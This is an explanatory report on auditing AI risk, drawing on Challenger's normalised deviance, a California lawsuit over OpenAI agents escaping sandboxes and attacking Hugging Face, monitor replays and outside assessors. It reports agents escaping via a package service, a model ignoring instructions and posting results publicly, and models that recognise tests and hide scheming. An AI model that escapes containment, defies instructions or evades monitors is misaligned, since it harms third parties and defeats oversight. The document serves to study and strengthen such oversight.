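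### How Challenger's damaged seals became normal

Early warning signs are easier to dismiss when previous ones led to nothing. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process *normalisation of deviance* in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the American space shuttle that broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board.

Hot gas had escaped through a joint that rubber rings were meant to seal in one of the shuttle's booster rockets. Engineers had first found gas damage to one of these rings in 1981, on the shuttle's second flight. The design did not allow for any damage. But the shuttle had come back safely, and the engineers worked out why the joint had held and how much damage it could tolerate. When damage appeared on later flights, they compared it with what they had already accepted. Engineers and managers at NASA and at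 Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, formally reviewed the problem and approved each flight. Over several years, they came to expect the damage and gave it an official safety margin.

On the night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers argued that the weather was too cold for the rings to seal properly. Their evidence was incomplete, and by then they had to make their case against a long record of approved flights. Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers, and NASA went ahead.

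By Vaughan's account, people mostly followed the safety rules, which is why so few of them saw anything wrong. She rejected the common explanation that managers had knowingly broken the rules to keep to the schedule. She also described *structural secrecy*, meaning that the way an organisation divides up work and passes on information can hide a danger even when nobody is trying to conceal it.

A risk budget with a fixed baseline would have helped here. If the engineers had compared each flight with an undamaged joint rather than with the previous flight, the growing gap would have been obvious. But the budget would still have depended on their estimate of how dangerous the damage was, and they sincerely believed that the joint had margin to spare.

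### Does California's case fit the pattern?

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company misled the public about safety and created a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state claims OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are the company's own reports of losing control, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. No court has ruled on the case.

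In the allegation closest to Vaughan's idea, California says OpenAI kept testing more powerful models despite evidence that its security measures could not reliably contain them, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the complaint calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable". The state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety and of obstructing the state's investigation.

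OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports his list of steps the company has taken since July, including publishing detailed reports and strengthening safeguards. Anthropic's and Meta's disclosures support his point about the rest of the industry, but they don't address the charge that OpenAI mishandled its own warnings. A fault that every developer has come to expect could also be an example of normalised deviance.

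Vaughan's pattern fits only if people at OpenAI examined an escape, judged it acceptable and then relied on that judgement when the next one came. The decision of 27 June comes closest, since responders understood at least part of what the agents were doing and let the test continue. The restart on 7 July fits less well, because OpenAI had treated the crash as a security incident and repaired the service before restarting. It was overconfident in the repair but had not accepted the escape as normal. The events of 26 May look more like structural secrecy, because one team saw the problem and the people who could have acted on it apparently did not.

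There is also evidence against normalisation. NASA kept flying the same joint before the Challenger accident, but Transformer reports that when another internal model ignored its instructions and posted test results publicly, OpenAI withdrew it and put it back into use only with better safeguards.

How to interpret the figure of 80 depends on whether most of the cases came before July and managers had signed off on each, or whether OpenAI found most of them afterwards by searching old records. Rob Bonta, the attorney general, blames a culture that put growth ahead of safety, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. His explanation is closer to the one Vaughan rejected than to her own. It may still be right about OpenAI, particularly if the state can prove that executives refused better monitoring to protect release dates, as two employees have said. In that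 case, changing the company's incentives would matter more than keeping a better ledger.

Whatever the court decides, a long run of harmless escapes is weak evidence of safety. Suppose each loss of control carries a 2% chance of catastrophe. The chance of getting through 80 of them without one is

0.98⁸⁰ ≈ 20%.

A clean record would therefore be unsurprising even at a level of risk that no company would knowingly accept. If each event had a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of a clean record across 80 events would be 67%. A company that had 80 such events every year would face a 33% yearly chance of catastrophe, or 3,300 points.

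A risk budget can make this mistake too if its estimators lower their figures each time an escape does no damage. A harmless escape is slight evidence that escapes are less dangerous than the estimators thought, but much stronger evidence that the barrier doesn't work. The fictional company therefore lets an escape raise an estimate but never lower one.

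## Checking that the system works

Suppose the fictional company ends its year with 7.4 points in the ledger and no catastrophe. Neither fact shows that the risk stayed under 10 points. The 7.4 is a sum of estimates, and even a company with a 5% yearly chance of catastrophe, fifty times the permitted risk, would avoid one in 95 years out of 100.

### How much a clean record proves

To show with 95% confidence that the yearly chance is under 0.1%, a company needs a clean record so long that a company at exactly 0.1% would have had only a 5% chance of achieving it:

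0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≈ 3,000 company-years.

Checking the company-wide limit this way is not feasible. Ten developers would need three centuries, and their models and safeguards would have to stay roughly the same throughout.

The parts of an estimate are easier to test. If staff stage 300 independent escapes and monitoring catches all of them, the true miss rate is probably under 1%, because a monitor that missed 1% would catch all 300 only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Smaller tests support much weaker claims. The head of evaluations justified her network exception with twenty staged escapes, of which monitoring missed three. That result is compatible with a true miss rate as high as 34%, but her high estimate was 20%. At 34%, the exception would use 2 points of the risk budget a year instead of 1.2.

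The tests also have to be independent. If the 300 escapes are thirty versions each of ten methods, and the monitor catches either all versions of a method or none, the company has in effect run only ten tests. Ten tests without a miss can only support the claim that the miss rate is below about 26%.

Staged tests may not resemble real cases. Staff can only stage the escapes they think of, and the agents that reached Hugging Face used a package service nobody had thought of as a way out. A model told to escape may also go about it differently from one with its own reason to. Models can sometimes tell when they are being tested. Digital Watch's *Researchers for OpenAI and Apollo find scheming behaviour in frontier AI models* explains that this awareness can suppress visible scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, without changing those aims. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing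 scheming in AI models* says the field is unprepared for models that recognise tests and whose reasoning people can't read.

Hostile testers help with the first problem because they look for methods the designers missed. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found a number of new vulnerabilities. A similar exercise at Anthropic in March 2026 found several. These results show that a system can pass routine tests for a long time and still have vulnerabilities that two people can find in three weeks, though they don't provide a miss rate.

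### What an auditor should ask for

An auditor at the fictional company picks 60 approvals at random and follows each one from the request to the ledger. She checks that the estimators wrote down their figures before seeing anyone else's, that the right person signed, and that the live system has the settings the ledger describes. If all 60 pass, the share of faulty approvals is probably below 5%. She also reads every approval between 0.45 and 0.5 points, because a cluster just under a director's approval limit suggests that people are lowering their estimates or splitting requests.

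This test can't find a change that nobody entered, so she also takes a month of records from the systems themselves, such as firewall settings, access lists and filter versions, and looks for the ledger entry behind each change. Any change without an entry gets an estimate straight away, and the team that made the change has to explain why the entry was missing.

A comparison of this kind could have exposed the gap in Anthropic's biological-weapons filters. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic first deployed models with these filters in May 2025, so the filters were missing from the contractor traffic from the start. Daily counts would have shown many exchanges and no filter results, but only if they had included the contractor platforms. This is why the auditor needs her list of systems to come from the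 infrastructure team's inventory and not from the ledger. Anthropic's August Risk Report also discloses a case of unmonitored agents with unrestricted access to sensitive resources, as thezvi notes, and the same comparison could find such agents too.

For exceptions that have expired, she tries the connection, for example by attempting to download a package from inside the sandbox on day 31.

She then compares old estimates with what the company has learned since. Suppose the estimators set each high estimate so that the true value should exceed it one time in ten, and the company has since measured 40 of the quantities they estimated. About 4 should have come out above the high estimate. If 11 did, the estimators are too optimistic, and the entries nobody can measure are probably too low as well. Corrections are also worth reading individually. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*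 (2026) calls Anthropic's revision of its chemical and biological rating after the filter gap "quiet". A board should see every such correction with its date, the old figure and the approvals that relied on that figure.

Refusals need the same attention as approvals. The auditor checks whether a refused request came back later in smaller pieces, and whether the team had already made the change before the refusal. A board can learn little from the number of refusals alone. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that follows OpenAI's restructuring, quotes court testimony by Zico Kolter of the company's Safety and Security Committee. He said the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that its requests for more data had caused other delays, and that nobody had pushed back. His testimony is useful evidence that the committee uses its power. But the group points out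 that the public doesn't know when or why it did so, and without the reasons nobody can tell whether the committee caught the most dangerous cases.

The last item is an unannounced drill. At three in the morning, the auditor plants signs of an escape in a real training run and times how long someone takes to look, to decide and to stop the run. The auditor measures each interval separately because each has a different remedy. OpenAI's Control Room, for example, shortens only the last one. Staff learn that it was a drill only after the run has stopped, since otherwise they might start to treat real alarms as drills. If each drill halts the run for an hour and that costs $50,000, four drills a year cost about $200,000.

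### Counting breaches, as banks do

Bank regulators check risk estimates against actual losses. A bank estimates its *value at risk*, a trading loss that it expects to exceed on only 1 day in 100. In 1996 the Basel Committee, an international body of bank supervisors, introduced rules under which the bank counts the days in the past year on which it lost more than this amount. An accurate model should produce about 2.5 of these breaches in 250 trading days. Up to four are acceptable. Five to nine normally mean that the bank must hold more capital against losses, and with ten or more the supervisor presumes that the model is wrong.

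Even 250 observations leave a lot of doubt about whether a bank's model is accurate. With an accurate model, losses will exceed the estimate five or more times in about 11% of years. A bank whose losses exceed its estimate twice as often as it claims will still have four or fewer such losses in about 44% of years.

An AI company can do this with minor incidents that happen often enough to count, such as agents trying to reach forbidden addresses or customers getting past a filter. Suppose the fictional company's estimates imply 12 sandbox incidents a year, and it finds 21. If the incidents are independent and 12 was right, the chance of seeing 21 or more is about 1%. The company therefore multiplies every escape probability in the ledger by 21/12, or 1.75, until the estimators have better evidence. This increase is its version of the extra capital. The company has to set the rule in advance,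 because a team about to lose points could otherwise argue that the year was unusual.

Counting incidents works less well for AI companies than counting losses does for banks, because a bank's losses appear in its accounts even if nobody looks for them, while an AI company counts only the incidents it detects. If better monitoring finds 80% of incidents instead of 50%, the count rises by 60% even though the danger hasn't changed. The company can correct for this using the detection rate from its staged tests. It also has to avoid punishing teams for high counts, or they will report fewer incidents.

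Neither kind of back-test reveals much about the worst cases. A bank's breach count is the same whether the bank lost slightly more than its estimate or ten times as much, and the number of sandbox incidents doesn't show how likely one is to become a catastrophe. Minor incidents are still worth counting because they can precede serious ones, as they did before the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's agents had learned during one training run to get around broken tools, and a rising count of such attempts would have been a reason to re-estimate the chance of an escape.

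### Replaying the Hugging Face attack

In October 2026, OpenAI described testing its new monitors on recorded activity from the July attack. Business Today reports that in the test, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

Detectors first look for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity, then other models review its reasoning and use of tools. Investigative agents can read the full record and decide whether a person needs to step in. OpenAI now applies this monitoring to all its frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations, and to internal use of its coding tool Codex. Wider coverage may matter as much as better detection, since OpenAI acknowledges that its earlier monitoring did not cover all the training and other work in which models used tools.

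In the replay, the new monitors recognised this attack. Even if staff had then taken about two and a half hours to act, as they did in September, they would have stopped the agents more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI built the system after studying the incident, so the monitors could have passed because they were designed around the details of that one attack. A monitor that raised an alarm about everything would also pass, so the result means little without the number of false alarms on ordinary work. The recorded agents also couldn't react to being watched, whereas live ones might have changed their methods.

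An alert also has to lead someone to stop the work, and the one on 27 June did not. The replay measures how fast a warning would have arrived, but not how people would have responded.

The September breach is better evidence in one respect, because the monitors flagged it as it happened and nobody knew beforehand that there was a breach to find, but it is only one case. OpenAI could learn more by having outsiders collect incident records from several developers, mix them with records of ordinary work, and run the monitors on the combined set, which the monitors' designers would not have seen.

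### An internal auditor for AI companies

Somebody inside the company has to run these checks regularly. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) divides internal audits into three levels. Model-level audits examine what a model can do and whether its safeguards hold. System-level audits test the controls around the model, such as access, logging and incident response. Governance-level audits check who makes decisions and what information they use.

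Model-level audits give the most direct evidence of danger, but they cost the most and go out of date fastest. Governance-level audits are cheap and stay current longer, but they may not reflect what is happening in the systems. Gomez and colleagues give the example of the credit agency Equifax, which had written risk registers and incident procedures in 2017 but left known flaws unpatched, and attackers exploited those flaws. An audit of a risk ledger needs both of the cheaper levels. A governance-level audit can check the signatures, but only a system-level audit can find a filter that someone loosened without asking.

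Gomez and colleagues favour a chief audit executive inside the company who brings in outside specialists. A purely internal team can examine the most sensitive material without it leaving the company, but outsiders may doubt the team's independence. A fully outsourced team looks more independent, but the company has to send it sensitive data, and it knows less about how the systems work. Engineers who move into audit should wait before examining controls they helped design.

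Annual audits are standard in other industries. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that a major AI model appears about every 110 days, so a yearly audit could be three releases behind. They suggest auditing stable matters such as decision rights yearly and the riskiest areas more often, and adding continuous automated checks. At the fictional company, software compares the ledger with system records every night, the auditor traces her sample every quarter, and she reviews the approval rules once a year.

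They also propose rapid reviews, lasting six to eight weeks, after an unexpected event. That would have been too slow in 2026. An OpenAI team first saw agents reaching the internet on 26 May, so a review that began that day would have finished between 7 and 21 July. The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July.

The proposal's examples range from weight protection to release decisions but do not include a company-wide risk total. An auditor could easily add one, since she would already have access to the entries and the systems they describe.

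### Outside reviews of Anthropic's reports

External review is more than a formality when the reviewer can publish criticism and get the company to change its text. METR has examined several of Anthropic's risk assessments, with access to material the public can't see. METR (2026) received an unredacted version of the company's report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 for its March 2026 review. In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that this section of the February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. METR (2026) also expected Anthropic to change the public version afterwards.

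The reviews are narrow, however. METR reviewed the August report's sections on misalignment and automated research, but the filter gap falls under a third section, on chemical and biological weapons. Reviewers also often have to rely on what the company tells them. Gomez and colleagues note that METR's review of an earlier sabotage report rested mainly on Anthropic's answers to detailed assumptions, with little direct inspection of the sensitive evidence. An auditor who asked whether monitoring was running on every platform and accepted a sincere but mistaken "yes" would have missed the contractor traffic.

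METR takes no payment for this work, though it accepts access to models and free use of them. Companies can still influence what it publishes. For its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the post.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 let outsiders work inside the company for longer. thezvi quotes their terms at length:

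| Assessor | What it examines | What it may see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models, training data, flagged behaviour, monitoring systems and researchers |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of saved model versions, training and test records, and monitoring records from that run |
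| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety case documents and researchers |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Internal models and systems, in less detail than the other agreements specify |

Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any removals affect its conclusions. Transluce has six weeks and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It hopes to return in early 2027 to study, among other things, how test results affect release decisions. METR's assessment covers one training run, within which it can set its own priorities. A second assessment, of monitoring, still depends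 on agreement about its scope. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

The restrictions on contact with staff are the ones that most hinder assessors from finding unrecorded changes. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. An engineer is more likely to mention a loosened filter on Slack than in a safety case. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the terms that the assessors themselves published support much of the magazine's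 criticism.

OpenAI replies that there are no standards yet for such assessments, that it expects the assessments to become deeper, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Some caution is reasonable, because giving more outsiders access increases the risk of theft. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys. The key gave access only to public models, and METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. But an assessor could read Slack on a company laptop in a company office without taking any data away.

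As thezvi points out, none of the four agreements covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. None covers the combined risk of everything OpenAI has approved either, and the assessors could not easily check such a total because OpenAI has not published one. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes a broader examination that covers a developer's internal incidents, whether its agents could do serious harm undetected, and how much AI is speeding up its research. Findings on the first two would improve many entries in a risk ledger, but someone would still have to add the entries up.

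The fictional company asks an outside firm to check the ledger's risk total once a year. The firm chooses a past date without warning, collects that day's live settings directly from the systems, and recalculates the total with its own estimates. If the ledger showed 7.4 points and the firm arrives at 11, the board gets both figures and a list of the entries that account for the difference.
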